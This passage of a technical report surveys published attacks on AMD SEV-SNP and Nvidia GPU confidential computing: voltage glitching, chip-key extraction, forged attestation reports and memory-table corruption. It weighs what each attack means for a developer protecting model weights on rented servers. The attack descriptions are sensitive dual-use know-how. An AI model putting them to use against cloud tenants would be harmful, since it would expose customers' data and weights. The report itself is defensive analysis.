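The success rates with tuned settings on Zen 2 and Zen 3 come from only six successes each, too few for a reliable comparison between generations. Although the rates were low, each attempt took about three seconds and ran without supervision. With these settings, the average wait for a success ranged from 13.5 minutes on Zen 1 to 46.5 minutes on Zen 3.

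The researchers needed less than four hours to prepare the Zen 3 system. SecurityWeek's *Voltage Glitching Attack on AMD Chips Poses Risk to Cloud Environments* took this as a sign that the real-world risk was much lower. That may be true for an attacker who must work unnoticed in a guarded data centre, but four hours of preparation would not stop someone who owns the chip and works on it at home.

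### What the researchers obtained

Once their own code ran on the Secure Processor, the researchers could install SEV firmware that ignored the customer's debugging setting and decrypted a VM's memory on request. They demonstrated this on a Zen 2 system with the latest SEV firmware, and Buhren and Jacob also list the method as working on SEV-SNP. The customer's attestation check would still succeed, because the VM's measurement covers only the VM, not the SEV firmware.

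The researchers also extracted the endorsement keys of all three processors. On the Zen 3 chip, one successful glitch was enough to get the chip's VCEK for every combination of firmware versions. The firmware's version number is in its signed header, and since the researchers were now signing the firmware, they could set the number to 255. The ROM code then did almost none of the hashing that normally hides the chip secret, and passed on values from which they could compute the VCEKs. To prove they had the keys, they signed the title of their paper with them, and anyone can check the signatures with public keys from AMD's servers.

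Those combinations include firmware versions that do not exist yet. AMD's specification lets customers download certificates for version numbers higher than those of any released firmware, so that they can update without delay. The same document lists a request beyond the latest version as an error, so it is unclear how far ahead this works. TCB recovery does not help against someone who holds this secret, as with Intel's fused secrets.

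### A chip in a laboratory and a customer far away

In AMD's first public response, a spokesperson told The Register that the attack needs physical access and can't be carried out remotely, according to Techzine's *AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization is not so secure after all*. Robert Buhren replied in TechRadar's *Researchers contradict AMD claims that SEV keys can't be extracted remotely* that the attacker needs access to some Epyc processor of the right generation, but not to the one running the victim's VM. An administrator could buy a processor, extract its keys and use them in the data centre without touching any machine there.

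Suppose the developer rents Milan servers to run its model, and an employee of the operator has bought another Milan processor and extracted its secret. The employee starts the developer's software in an ordinary VM with no memory encryption. When the developer's key broker sends its nonce, the employee writes a false report containing the nonce, the measurement the broker expects, the newest firmware versions and a public key whose matching private key the employee holds. The employee then computes the VCEK for those versions and signs the report with it.

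The broker requests AMD's certificate for this chip and these versions. AMD supplies a real one because the chip that supposedly signed the report is real, though it may be switched off in another country. The signature is correct and the certificates lead to AMD's root, so the broker encrypts the key for the weights with the employee's public key.

An attacker can also target a VM that is already running on an untouched SEV-SNP server. In SEV-SNP, a helper called a migration agent moves VMs and can obtain the key to the exported memory. Buhren and Krachenfels describe how an attacker could use a false report to get the customer to accept a malicious agent. The attacker needs access to the operator's management tools, but not to the server itself.

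Most of the broker's checks do not detect the false report. The table compares a chip the attacker bought elsewhere with one the operator has used in its own servers.

| The broker's check | Secret from a bought Milan chip | Secret from one of the operator's Milan chips |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and certificate chain | Accepts the false report | Accepts it |
| Nonce | Accepts it | Accepts it |
| Measurement of the developer's software | Accepts it | Accepts it |
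| Minimum firmware version | Accepts it | Accepts it |
| List of the operator's chip identities | Rejects it | Accepts it |
| Revocation of the chip | Rejects it only after someone has discovered the theft | The same |
| Refusal of all Milan processors | Rejects it | Rejects it |

The hard part of checking chip identities is obtaining a trustworthy list. AMD's key server cannot provide one because its interface has no methods for enumeration, according to the IETF's *AMD Key Distribution Service*. A list from the operator protects the developer against a dishonest employee but not against a dishonest company, which can add the bought chip to it.

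AMD also offers each cloud company its own key, the VLEK, described in *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023). A broker that accepts only reports signed with its own cloud company's VLEK would reject a report signed with the VCEK of a chip that an attacker bought. But Shen and Qin's *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) explains that when the VLEK is sent to a server, that server's VCEK protects it. An attacker who has the secret of one of the company's own chips could therefore probably obtain the VLEK too.

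AMD has limited means of revoking a single chip's certificate. It publishes a revocation list for each product in the standard internet format, which identifies a certificate by its issuer and serial number. AMD's specification gives every VCEK certificate the serial number zero, so an ordinary entry could not single out one chip. AMD could instead stop issuing certificates for a chip once it learned of a theft, but the certificates last seven years and a thief could download some in advance. A broker that always requests certificates directly from AMD would notice that AMD had stopped issuing them, but one that accepts them from the operator would not.

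The simplest protection against secrets extracted this way is to refuse Milan processors altogether. AMD has a separate root key for Milan, so the broker only has to remove that key from the ones it trusts. The developer then has to rent newer servers.

### AMD's threat model and the proposed fixes

AMD acknowledged the 2021 findings but gave the researchers no official statement. In August 2023, after members of the same group had used voltage glitching against the security module in Ryzen desktop and laptop processors, AMD stated in *fTPM Voltage Fault Injection* that physical attacks "are not part of the threat protection model" for those products. AMD believed that the method worked only on individual units and required prolonged physical access. It took the same position on SEV-SNP in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), its response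 to TEE.fail, and said that it planned no mitigations.

The harm from this attack isn't limited to the machine under attack. A customer can choose an operator with guards and cameras and still receive a false report, because the attacker worked on a different chip somewhere else. A vendor can reasonably say that it can't defend a chip against someone with tools and unlimited time, but that exclusion makes sense to a customer only if the harm stays with the attacked machine. AMD had also promised, when it introduced SEV in 2016, that even a malicious administrator at a cloud data centre could not get at the data in a customer's VM, according to its white paper as quoted by Buhren and Krachenfels.

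Shen and Qin extracted the same chip secret in 2026 with software alone, so the argument about physical access is no longer decisive for Milan.

Buhren and Krachenfels suggested ways AMD could make it harder to run foreign code on future chips, such as adding circuits that detect sudden voltage changes, like those in smartcards, or making the ROM code repeat its important checks. They did not expect either measure to stop every fault. They also warned against relying on encrypted commands between the processor and its voltage regulator, since an attacker can manipulate the power supply elsewhere.

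They also suggested limiting what foreign code can obtain. The VCEK depends on a version number that the signer writes in the header, regardless of what the code does. If the ROM code had mixed a hash of the firmware into the secret, the researchers' code would have received a secret that matched only that code and couldn't be used to imitate AMD's firmware. But every update would then produce a new key, even if it had nothing to do with security, and a chip could no longer compute the keys for older versions, which it can do now under SEV-SNP.

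### Zen 4 and Zen 5

The 2021 experiments ended with Zen 3, then AMD's newest design, and the 2023 bulletin names only Zen 1 to Zen 3, so neither shows that later chips resist voltage glitching. AMD told Tom's Hardware in 2023 (*AMD TPM Exploit*) that it was developing hardware protections for future products to limit such techniques, but did not describe them. Shen and Qin found that Zen 4 and Zen 5, unlike Milan, check a hash of the firmware after decrypting it. This blocks the software attack that first got them into Milan's Secure Processor, but it does not defend against glitching.

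More recent evidence suggests that the newer designs can also be attacked. On 11 August 2026, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) disclosed that someone with physical access could, under certain conditions, run their own code on the Secure Processor of Epyc chips from Zen 3 to Zen 5. AMD credits the report to Muyan Shen and does not describe the method. It again places the attack outside its threat model, but this time it provided mitigations, releasing those for the main server processors in November and December 2025.

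The Milan update did not raise the bootloader's version number, so a customer who checks only that number can't tell whether a server has the fix. The bulletin lists a separate "platform info" bit alongside the mitigated versions. It does not mention whether the attack could reach the chip secret, and no update could repair the loss of that secret.

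## AMD's microcode check and start-up sequence: software attacks of 2025 and 2026

AMD answered the voltage attack by placing physical attacks outside its threat model. It can't exclude attacks by the server's own software, because SEV-SNP exists to resist them. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) explains that AMD's threat model allows for an attacker who controls both the hypervisor and the BIOS. Between February 2025 and November 2026, researchers published at least seven attacks that fall within that threat model.

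### A microcode signature that outsiders could forge

AMD can't change the microcode built into a chip, so it ships corrections as updates that the BIOS or the operating system loads after each start. Each update includes an AMD public key and a signature. As the Secure Processor does with its firmware, the processor compares the key's hash with a stored value and then uses the key to check the signature, which covers a hash of the new code. The check is safe only if nobody can find a different key or different code with the same hash.

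Google researchers found that AMD's microcode check used an unsuitable hash function, and they reported it in September 2024, according to SecurityWeek. In March 2025 they identified the function as AES-CMAC. It is designed to let two parties who share a secret key check that nobody has altered a message between them, but anyone who has the key can easily forge a message that passes. AMD had put the same key in its processors since Zen 1, so extracting it from one chip revealed the key used in the others. The key was also printed as an example in a US standards document. The researchers created their own public key with the same hash as AMD's, and the processors then accepted microcode that the researchers had signed. The flaw affected Zen 1 to Zen 4, and AMD added Zen 5 to the list in April 2025.

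The attack requires administrator control of the host, which every cloud operator has. Altered microcode is dangerous because it helps carry out the VM's own instructions after the processor has decrypted the data. It also has special rights inside the chip. According to *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026), AMD assigns trust levels from 0, the highest, to 7. The Secure Processor has level 0, microcode has level 2, and the hypervisor and attached devices have level 7.

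Google's team demonstrated the flaw with a test update for Milan and Genoa that made the processor's random-number instruction always return 4. The developer's confidential VM needs random numbers to create the key pair that protects the key broker's reply. An operator who could predict those numbers might be able to work out the private key and use it to decrypt the key for the weights. The attestation report would still describe the developer's software correctly.

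The faulty check is in the chip's built-in code, so the corrected check must be in place before the operator's software can load an update. AMD therefore paired new microcode with an update for the Secure Processor, which starts before the main cores. According to AMD, some platforms also needed new SEV firmware before attestation could show the fix. After the operator updates the BIOS and restarts the server, a customer can check the attestation report for the fix. Because the VCEK depends on the microcode version, a server running the old microcode can't sign a report as if it had been updated.

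### The Reverse Map Table

Encryption alone does not stop a hypervisor from moving or replacing a VM's memory. SEV produces the same encrypted data whenever a VM writes the same content to the same address. A hypervisor could save an encrypted page and put it back later, and the VM would decrypt the old contents without detecting the change.

SEV-SNP prevents this with the Reverse Map Table (RMP), which records the owner of each 4-kilobyte page of memory and the address the owner uses for it. Each time a program uses memory, the hardware checks the table and blocks access if the owner or the address is wrong. A separate unit, the IOMMU, uses the same table to check requests from devices such as network cards and GPUs.

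AMD keeps the table in main memory, and some of its entries protect the table's own pages by forbidding the hypervisor to write to them. Schlüter and Shinde (2025), in *RMPocalypse*, call this a catch-22, because the table cannot protect itself until those entries exist. AMD has the Secure Processor create them. When the hypervisor asks it to switch on SEV-SNP, the Secure Processor fills in the table while the chip is supposed to block every other write to it.

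The table also protects a page that the Secure Processor stores in main memory for each VM. This page holds the VM's measurement and the customer's settings, including whether to allow debugging. The Secure Processor encrypts the page but does not check later for changes to the encrypted contents. It relies on the table to keep the hypervisor out. An attacker who can alter the table can therefore alter the page, with two serious results.

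One is access to the VM's memory through the debugging function that the 2021 attack also abused. The attacker can't read the encrypted debugging setting, but overwriting it produces an unpredictable value that has an even chance of switching debugging on. In 1,006 runs, Schlüter and colleagues needed an average of 1.97 attempts, which took 1.59 milliseconds. They made the change after the VM had passed attestation, and the VM could not detect it. Project Zero, a Google security research team, had proposed this method in an earlier review of SEV-SNP.

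The other is a false attestation report. The operator starts the developer's genuine image and copies its encrypted measurement. It then starts an altered image and replaces that VM's measurement with the copy. When the altered VM requests a report, the Secure Processor signs one containing the genuine image's measurement. This worked every time in the tests by Schlüter and colleagues.

The operator doesn't need to copy a key from the chip, because the chip itself signs the false report. Checking reports against a list of the operator's chip identities therefore gives no protection. But the operator also gets no key to use elsewhere, so a firmware fix can end the attack.

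### RMPocalypse, Fabricked and Mior: interfering with the set-up

RMPocalypse, published in October 2025, used a gap in the barrier that should keep the main cores away from the table during set-up. With a single write, the hypervisor could open an entry that protects the table and then change the other entries. According to a security notice from the server maker MiTAC Computing, AMD reproduced the problem and called it a race condition, meaning that the outcome depends on which of two operations happens first.

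In Fabricked, the Secure Processor's writes never reached the table. The parts of an AMD server chip communicate over an internal network called the Infinity Fabric, which has separate routing rules for memory addresses and device addresses. The Secure Processor sets the memory rules before the main cores start. The BIOS sets the device rules, because the motherboard's maker knows what is attached to the board, and then asks the Secure Processor to lock them. The researchers altered the BIOS to leave out this request, and the Secure Processor's firmware switched on SEV-SNP without checking the lock.

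The unlocked device rules could be exploited even though SEV-SNP keeps nothing important in device memory. Schlüter and colleagues discovered that the fabric applied these rules first when the Secure Processor accessed ordinary memory. They added a device rule that covered the table's address but had no valid destination, so the fabric discarded the entries the Secure Processor tried to write there. Start-up finished without an error, and the table still contained whatever the hypervisor had put in it.

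The researchers couldn't tell whether this routing order was a hardware bug or intentional, and they thought changing it might require a new generation of chips. In its bulletin, *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), AMD attributes the flaw to the missing lock check. It fixed the flaw with new firmware.

Mior, an attack that a team at ETH Zurich made public in November 2026, sent the Secure Processor's reads and writes to a graphics card. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the team believes the Secure Processor checks its table entries by reading them back. A graphics card can store and return these entries. *Mior* (2026) explains that the start-up checks therefore passed while critical protections in the real table stayed uninitialised. Needing a graphics card is unlikely to be an obstacle for an operator that rents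 out AI servers.

The team switched on debugging and used it to read and change a VM's memory in all 1,000 attempts. The team also produced false attestation reports. Both attacks worked with ciphertext hiding turned on, an option that stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted form of a VM's memory. The team describes Mior as a separate flaw from Fabricked and also reproduced the attack on firmware from before the Fabricked fix.

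### BreakFAST and Staleus: attacks on a working table

BreakFAST is a confused deputy attack, in which someone with few rights tricks a more powerful program into acting for them. A hypervisor can change the addresses at which some of the chip's internal components respond, but the chip blocks many of the hypervisor's writes to them. Giersfeld and colleagues gave one of these components the same address as some ordinary memory, then asked the Secure Processor to perform a permitted operation on that memory. The fabric delivered the resulting write to the component, which accepted it because it came from the Secure Processor. The attack does not depend on a faulty start-up or a modified BIOS.

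This gave the researchers control of the network that configures the chip. They used it to switch off the IOMMU's checks, so any device the hypervisor controlled could read and write the memory of confidential VMs. They then enabled debugging and falsified reports as in Fabricked, succeeding every time and taking 1 to 25 milliseconds.

*Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) is the same kind of attack, although it doesn't redirect anything. It changes a setting so that the Secure Processor reads main memory without checking whether the main cores' caches hold newer data. The Secure Processor then works with old data, and its own changes can be lost when a cache writes its contents back to memory. The researchers used this to falsify the Secure Processor's records about a VM.

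| Attack | What the attacker interfered with | Control needed | Shown on |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMPocalypse | The barrier around the table during set-up | Hypervisor | Zen 3, 4 and 5 |
| Fabricked | The Secure Processor's writes, which the fabric discarded | Hypervisor and BIOS | Zen 5 |
| BreakFAST | The Secure Processor's writes, which reached internal components | Hypervisor | Zen 4 and 5 |
| Staleus | The Secure Processor's view of memory | Hypervisor | Zen 4 and 5 |
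| Mior | The Secure Processor's reads and writes, which went to a graphics card | Hypervisor, BIOS and a device such as a graphics card | Zen 5 |

The gaps in the last column are partly due to the equipment the researchers had. The Fabricked and Mior teams had no Zen 3 or Zen 4 system on which they could change the BIOS. AMD's description of the Fabricked flaw mentions only Zen 5, but the same bulletin lists corrected firmware for Milan and Genoa too.

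According to the researchers' *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)*, AMD designed the Infinity Fabric for servers whose owners trust their BIOS and hypervisor. These attacks all arise because SEV-SNP treats both as hostile but still lets them configure parts of the fabric. The Secure Processor therefore has to detect every dangerous setting, and the researchers doubt that anyone can test all the combinations. They expect a fix to require a new design, so more attacks of this kind will probably follow.

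Official severity scores make these attacks look less serious. SecurityWeek reports a score of 6.0 out of 10 for RMPocalypse, and AMD gives Fabricked 5.9. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-61971* (2026), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, also lists 5.9 for one of the two BreakFAST flaws. The scoring system lowers the score when an attacker needs administrator rights. That makes sense on an ordinary server, where an administrator can read everything anyway, but SEV-SNP is meant to stop attacks by the administrator.

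AMD also scores Fabricked and Staleus as causing no loss of confidentiality, although the researchers used both to read the memory of VMs. In *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access*, AMD scores Staleus at only 4.0 and says that it depends on precise timing, but Schlüter and Shinde report that it succeeded every time. An operator that installs fixes in order of their scores would fix these flaws late.

The number of attacks on AMD does not show that Intel's TDX is safer. Intel supplies signed code that checks how the BIOS has configured the machine, while AMD gives the BIOS more freedom and relies on the Secure Processor to check the result. Schlüter and colleagues considered studying Intel's check too but gave up because Intel has not documented it. A Project Zero review of TDX found no weakness that a malicious BIOS could use, but its reviewers complained about the lack of specifications and source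 code. AMD has published the source code of some of its SEV firmware, which helped researchers find the AMD flaws.

### Skyfall: secrets left in the cache

Skyfall, by a team from ETH Zurich and Google, became public in the same week as Mior. It lets a hypervisor read secrets, but unlike the other attacks it doesn't change a VM's memory or produce false reports.

An AMD processor can store a piece of data in any of several places in its cache. To save time, it predicts the place from a short hash of the address and checks the full address afterwards. Two addresses can have the same hash, so the processor may briefly use the wrong data, which an attacker can recover from differences in timing. AMD disclosed a group of flaws of this type, called Transient Scheduler Attacks, in July 2025. *SKYFALL* shows that the processor also computes these hashes for memory that an attacker's program cannot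 normally reach. The attacker can pick an ordinary address with a matching hash and read the data that the protected access left behind.

The hypervisor gets a VM's data into the cache by making the VM fail to start. Before the failure, the processor loads part of the VM's saved state, including the contents of its registers, which hold the values a program is working on. After a failed start, the processor skips the usual clean-up.

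The researchers recovered a disk-encryption key this way, but they had modified the test VM to pause while the key was in its registers. Against an unmodified VM, an attacker would have to find the right moment using SEV-Step, a published technique that lets a hypervisor run a VM in very small steps. The developer's key for the weights is a plausible target because software also has to load it into registers to use it.

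Skyfall also exposed AMD's microcode updates in decrypted form. This lets independent researchers study a part of the trusted computing base that AMD keeps closed, but it also lets attackers compare an update with the previous version to see which flaw it repairs. It does not let anyone sign an altered update.

### From AMD's fix to the customer's server

AMD sends a firmware package to server makers, which build it into a BIOS for each model. The operator then installs the BIOS and restarts the machine. In its May 2026 bulletin on Epyc processors, AMD tells customers to ask their server maker for the right version. Large cloud operators often have their own motherboards, so they may also help produce the BIOS that is supposed to deliver the fix.

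The table gives dates for four of the flaws and includes only fixes for AMD's main server processors. Fixes for embedded versions mostly came later.

| Flaw | Researchers told AMD | AMD sent fixes to server makers | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microcode check | September 2024 | December 2024 | February 2025 |
| Fabricked | 3 August 2025 | 26 November to 15 December 2025 | 14 April 2026 |
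| BreakFAST | 26 September 2025 | By May 2026 | 12 May 2026 |
| Staleus | September 2025 | 26 November to 15 December 2025 | 9 June 2026 |

Keeping a flaw secret until operators have installed the fix works well when customers can trust the operator. Schlüter and colleagues point out that in confidential computing, cloud companies may be the attackers, yet they have to learn of a flaw before their customers do. The Fabricked team told only AMD and left it to inform everyone else. AMD had new firmware for server makers more than four months before it published its advice to customers. During that time, a dishonest operator with access to the new firmware could have compared it with the old version to find the flaw.

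The details of Mior and Skyfall became public before the full fix was ready. AMD lists new SEV firmware for Mior and new microcode for Skyfall, both dated 12 August 2026. In mid-November, when the attacks were disclosed, AMD still planned to send server makers the platform firmware for Skyfall that month and for Mior in December. Server makers then have to prepare their own versions alongside plenty of other work. Kovacs (2026), in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*, counted more than 50 new advisories from Intel and AMD that week, covering over 200 vulnerabilities, some with no fix available.

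A customer can check the attestation report for the Fabricked fix without trusting the operator. AMD's bulletin gives the lowest acceptable SEV firmware version as 5 for Turin, 28 for Genoa and 29 for Milan. On Milan, the report must also show a separate mitigation bit. This check works even against an operator who uses Fabricked, because the attack does not change the VCEK. The operator can make an unpatched server misreport the developer's software but can't make it pass as a patched server. On Milan, however, an attacker who has extracted the chip secret can get around this check.

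AMD lists no value to look for with Staleus. The packages that fix it on Genoa and Turin also fix Fabricked, so an honest operator whose server shows the version that fixes Fabricked has probably installed both fixes. A dishonest operator might combine the new AMD-signed SEV firmware with an older BIOS, since nobody verifies the BIOS.

For Mior and Skyfall, a customer can require at least the August versions of the SEV firmware and microcode, because the attestation report covers both. AMD still tells customers to get the BIOS update, so a server that passes this check may not have the complete fix. A developer who suspects the operator has good reason to withhold the key to the model weights until AMD and the server maker have delivered the rest of the fix. A developer who mainly fears outside hackers can take more risk, at least with Mior, because an intruder would have to take over the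 hypervisor, replace the BIOS and restart the server without the operator noticing.

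## Nvidia's GPU attestation and the 2026 breaks of an earlier GPU

A fully patched AMD or Intel processor protects the developer's weights only until they move to the GPU, so the key broker also needs evidence about the GPU. Nvidia introduced confidential computing in its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and kept it in the next generation, Blackwell. The older A100 does not have it. Researchers broke the protections of the A100's chip, the GA100, three times between June and November 2026. They did so through signed firmware and fuses, which the newer GPUs also depend on.

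### An identity key in the fuses

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the 2026 MLSys conference, reconstructs how an H100 proves what it is. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique Device Identity Key into each GPU's fuses. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the chip never exposes this private key to software, firmware or the host system.

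The GPU signs its reports with a second key, the attestation key, which it derives from a fused secret and from measurements of its firmware. Call the secret S and the measurements m. In simplified form, the attestation key is

A = F(S, m)

where F mixes the two so that any change to the measured firmware gives a different key. The GPU then uses the Device Identity Key to sign a certificate for A.

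Buhren and Krachenfels had recommended much the same to AMD, so that altered firmware would receive only its own key. This protection fails if the attacker's code can also use the Device Identity Key, since the attacker could then certify any attestation key.

A verifier works with five certificates. The GPU supplies the attestation certificate and the device identity certificate. The Nvidia driver, which runs inside the confidential VM, supplies certificates for the GPU model and for the Nvidia authority that signed the device identity certificate, along with Nvidia's root certificate. The verifier replaces the driver's copy of the root certificate with its own, because a compromised driver could otherwise present a complete but false chain.

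Intel's (2026) sample result for Blackwell GPUs shows a GPU certificate chain that expires on the last day of 9999, whereas AMD's chip certificates last seven years. If someone steals a GPU's identity key, a verifier can't rely on the certificate expiring and has to learn of the theft through revocation.

### From power-on to the first report

Gu and colleagues pieced together the order in which Hopper's security processors check and start one another, partly from a post by an Nvidia engineer and partly from Nvidia's open-source driver:

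1. On some boards, a separate controller made by Microchip checks the firmware of the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), a small processor inside the GPU.
2. The FSP's own read-only code checks the same firmware again and starts it.
3. The FSP checks and starts the first firmware of the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU.
4. That firmware checks and loads the GSP's main software.
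5. The GSP starts SEC2, another security processor, which decrypts incoming data and, according to Nvidia's patents, produces the attestation report.

The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the FSP as the GPU's internal root of trust. The FSP starts as soon as the GPU has power, without waiting for the server's main processor. The driver then only has to send it a message with the GSP firmware's location, a hash, a public key and a signature.

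Nvidia usually ships the GSP firmware with the driver, which is part of the developer's own VM image. The developer should therefore be able to install a fix for that firmware directly, whereas AMD's customers have to wait for the operator. The operator still controls the firmware stored on the card, including the VBIOS, the GPU's equivalent of a BIOS.

Outsiders can't follow the whole sequence because the GSP hands over to SEC2 inside the chip, where no one can observe it. In a 2023 talk, Nvidia said that the FSP, not SEC2, handles attestation. Gu and colleagues consider this difference unimportant for security because both processors belong to the trusted part of the GPU. But it matters for judging a future break, since a flaw would be much more serious in a processor that can use the identity key than in one that can't.

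### What Nvidia still supplies when the developer checks

Nvidia runs three online services for attestation. The Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) service publishes the reference values for Nvidia's firmware and drivers. The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) service reports whether Nvidia has revoked a certificate. The Nvidia Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) examines a GPU's evidence and returns a signed verdict.

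A developer can do most of what NRAS does by running a verifier inside the confidential VM. The verifier checks the certificate chain, queries the OCSP service for the certificates' revocation status and requests a report from the GPU. The report contains 64 measurement records and lists the driver and VBIOS versions. The verifier downloads Nvidia's reference values for those versions, checks Nvidia's signature on them and compares them with the measurements in the report.

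| What the verifier checks | Can it run locally? | What it needs from Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate signatures | Yes | The root certificate, obtained in advance |
| Revocation | Only the request and the check of the answer | A current answer from the OCSP service |
| The report's signature and nonce | Yes | Nothing more |
| Firmware and driver measurements | Yes | Signed reference values from the RIM service |
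| Minimum firmware version | Yes, if the developer sets one | Notice of which versions have flaws |

The last check is easy to overlook. The verifier fetches the reference values for whatever version the GPU reports, so a match shows that the firmware is what Nvidia released under that number, not that the version is recent. Nvidia could withdraw the certificate behind an old set of values, but a developer who wants to exclude a version with a known flaw shouldn't rely on that. Intel's sample result includes both version numbers, so the key broker can enforce its own minimum.

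If all the checks succeed, the user can switch the GPU to a "ready" state. The security company CENSUS tested H100s with Intel TDX on Google Cloud and found that the GPU would not run workloads until the VM had set this state after each restart (*Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI*, 2025). But the attestation report does not record the ready state, so a remote customer can't confirm it from the report.

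Intel offers a local GPU verifier as an alternative to sending the evidence to NRAS. Developers can use it to check the evidence themselves, but it still gets reference values and certificate status from Nvidia, so Nvidia decides which firmware counts as good and which chips are revoked. CENSUS also found that customers could not independently verify some of the firmware they have to trust.

The developer also depends on Nvidia's services being available. Intel warns that if NRAS is slow or offline, Intel's combined service returns no attestation token, and the nonce may expire while a customer waits. A server that restarts during an outage may therefore be unable to get the key for the weights. The developer will be tempted to let the broker skip the GPU check during outages, but then an operator who can block the connection to NRAS could avoid the check.

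Nvidia says attestation typically happens once, at start-up. A server that has already loaded a model will therefore keep running it if Nvidia later revokes the GPU's certificate. Repeating the check every few hours would detect the revocation and could stop new prompts from reaching the server.

### Two reports for one server

The confidential VM holds the weights before they go to the GPU, runs Nvidia's driver and is allowed to configure the GPU. The driver and the GSP agree on a shared secret, from which they derive the keys for traffic between the CPU and GPU. Gu and colleagues list 44 such keys on an H100: 6 for the GSP, 6 for SEC2 and 32 for the engines that copy data in and out.

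On the processor's side, the driver distributes these keys inside the VM. An operator who can read the VM's memory, as in the attacks on AMD's Reverse Map Table, could take the weights before they reach the GPU, or look for the keys and decrypt the traffic. Even a perfect GPU report would not reveal either attack. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) requires an Intel processor with TDX or an AMD processor with SEV, and only recommends SEV-SNP. The developer should treat SEV-SNP as a requirement on AMD processors, because the original SEV lacks the Reverse Map Table.

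Intel Trust Authority can check both chips at once, which Intel calls composite attestation. Software in the VM collects a TDX quote and separate evidence from up to eight GPUs, and sends everything to Intel. Intel's service checks the quote and forwards the GPU evidence to NRAS. It then verifies the signature on Nvidia's verdict and includes the verdict in its own signed token, which goes to the key broker.

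Nvidia describes a different division of work, in which NRAS verifies a bundle that combines the GPU's report with measurements from TDX or SEV-SNP. Intel and Nvidia may be describing different products or giving different levels of detail. The developer should find out which service examined the processor's evidence, because in Intel's arrangement NRAS verifies only the GPU.

A combined token still contains two separate findings. Intel says that the GPU server may be local or remote, and two genuine reports do not by themselves show that the chips belong to the same machine. Chuang and colleagues exploited this gap with a borrowed GPU report. The broker needs a further link between the GPU and the VM that will receive the weights.

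CENSUS points out that an attestation service is one more party to trust. It advises customers to check the signature on the service's token and to compare the values in the token with those in the evidence they submitted.

### Weights in GPU memory

In Nvidia's own documents, Nertney and Mandakolathur say that both Hopper and Blackwell GPUs encrypt whatever enters or leaves them. When data arrives, the GPU moves it into a protected region of memory, decrypts it there and works on it. These documents do not support Asad and Grunseid's description of data on Blackwell GPUs as encrypted in GPU memory.

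One sentence in their white paper leaves it unclear whether GPU memory is encrypted, because it mentions keys for encrypting and decrypting "the virtual machine and GPU memories". Their account of the data flow doesn't describe encrypting the GPU's memory chips, and their list of Blackwell's improvements doesn't include it. Gu and colleagues state that code and data have to be unencrypted in GPU memory while the GPU uses them. The developer should assume this is true of both generations.

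Blackwell does improve on Hopper by encrypting the traffic between GPUs. A large model usually needs several GPUs, which exchange data over Nvidia's NVLink connections. In a Hopper server with eight GPUs assigned to one VM, this traffic is unencrypted, so an operator with equipment that could tap NVLink might read it. Gu and colleagues attribute the lack of encryption to performance.

Both generations usually pass data between the VM and the GPU through shared memory that the operator can see. The sender encrypts the data and copies it into the shared memory, and the receiver decrypts it. Blackwell is designed to avoid this extra copying by encrypting the connection itself and reading the VM's memory directly. Gu and colleagues found that Nvidia's driver version 590 did not yet support this on either generation, and that Linux gained the first parts of the support it needs in February 2026.

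Because the weights are unencrypted in GPU memory, the developer relies on the chip package around the memory and on access controls in the GPU that block the operator's software from the protected region. Nvidia's firmware sets up those controls, so someone who could run their own code on the GPU with high enough privileges might read the weights without breaking any encryption.

### What outsiders could inspect on the H100

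Gu's team, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, looked for gaps in these protections on a server with AMD processors and eight H100s. They assigned one GPU at a time to a confidential VM, because their machine did not support more. They could modify Nvidia's open-source kernel drivers to record what passed through them. To study the closed-source parts, they substituted their own versions of libraries that Nvidia's software calls, and compared what they saw with descriptions in Nvidia's patents.

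First they tested the barrier that hides the GPU's control registers from the host. They read the whole 16-megabyte range of register addresses, about 4.2 million positions, with confidential computing off and then on. With it off, 7.94 percent of the positions returned a value. With it on, 99.78 percent returned zero and only 1,042 returned anything meaningful. Nvidia says it leaves some registers open so that operators can manage the GPU. But it has not published what each one does, so nobody outside the company can tell whether all 1,042 are harmless.

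The researchers then followed six routes by which data and commands travel between the VM and the GPU.

| Route | What travels on it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | Management commands and replies | The contents are encrypted, but the host can read and alter information about the queue |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Data the driver reads from or writes to GPU memory | The contents are encrypted, but timing may reveal the size of a transfer |
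| Memory faults | Records of failed memory accesses | The records are encrypted, but the host can see when a new one arrives |
| Unified memory | Commands that manage memory shared by processor and GPU | Most are encrypted; some set-up data for SEC2 is not |
| Memory scrubbing | Commands to erase memory after use | The commands are signed but readable, and the completion signals are unprotected |
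| CUDA | Model weights, user data and the programs that run on the GPU | Unknown, because Nvidia's software is closed |

The gaps in the first five routes could let an operator follow what the GPU is doing and, in some cases, interfere with it. An operator who changed the queue information, for instance, might make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder management commands, but could not forge new ones. The unprotected completion signals for scrubbing are a concern because the driver relies on them to confirm that the GPU has erased the data. Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting the exposed information and hiding timing differences. They reported all their findings to Nvidia.

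*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* did not recover weights, prompts or a device key. Its conference slides conclude that Nvidia secures bulk data but not always the context around it.

That conclusion is less certain for CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its GPUs, which matters most to the developer because the weights travel through it. The researchers saw CUDA fetch encryption keys and call a standard encryption library, as it would in a properly protected transfer. They could not see how it handled every piece of data, and they label their account of the rest as speculation. They also could not read the GPU's firmware, where a mistake could expose the protected memory.

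### Three ways into the GA100

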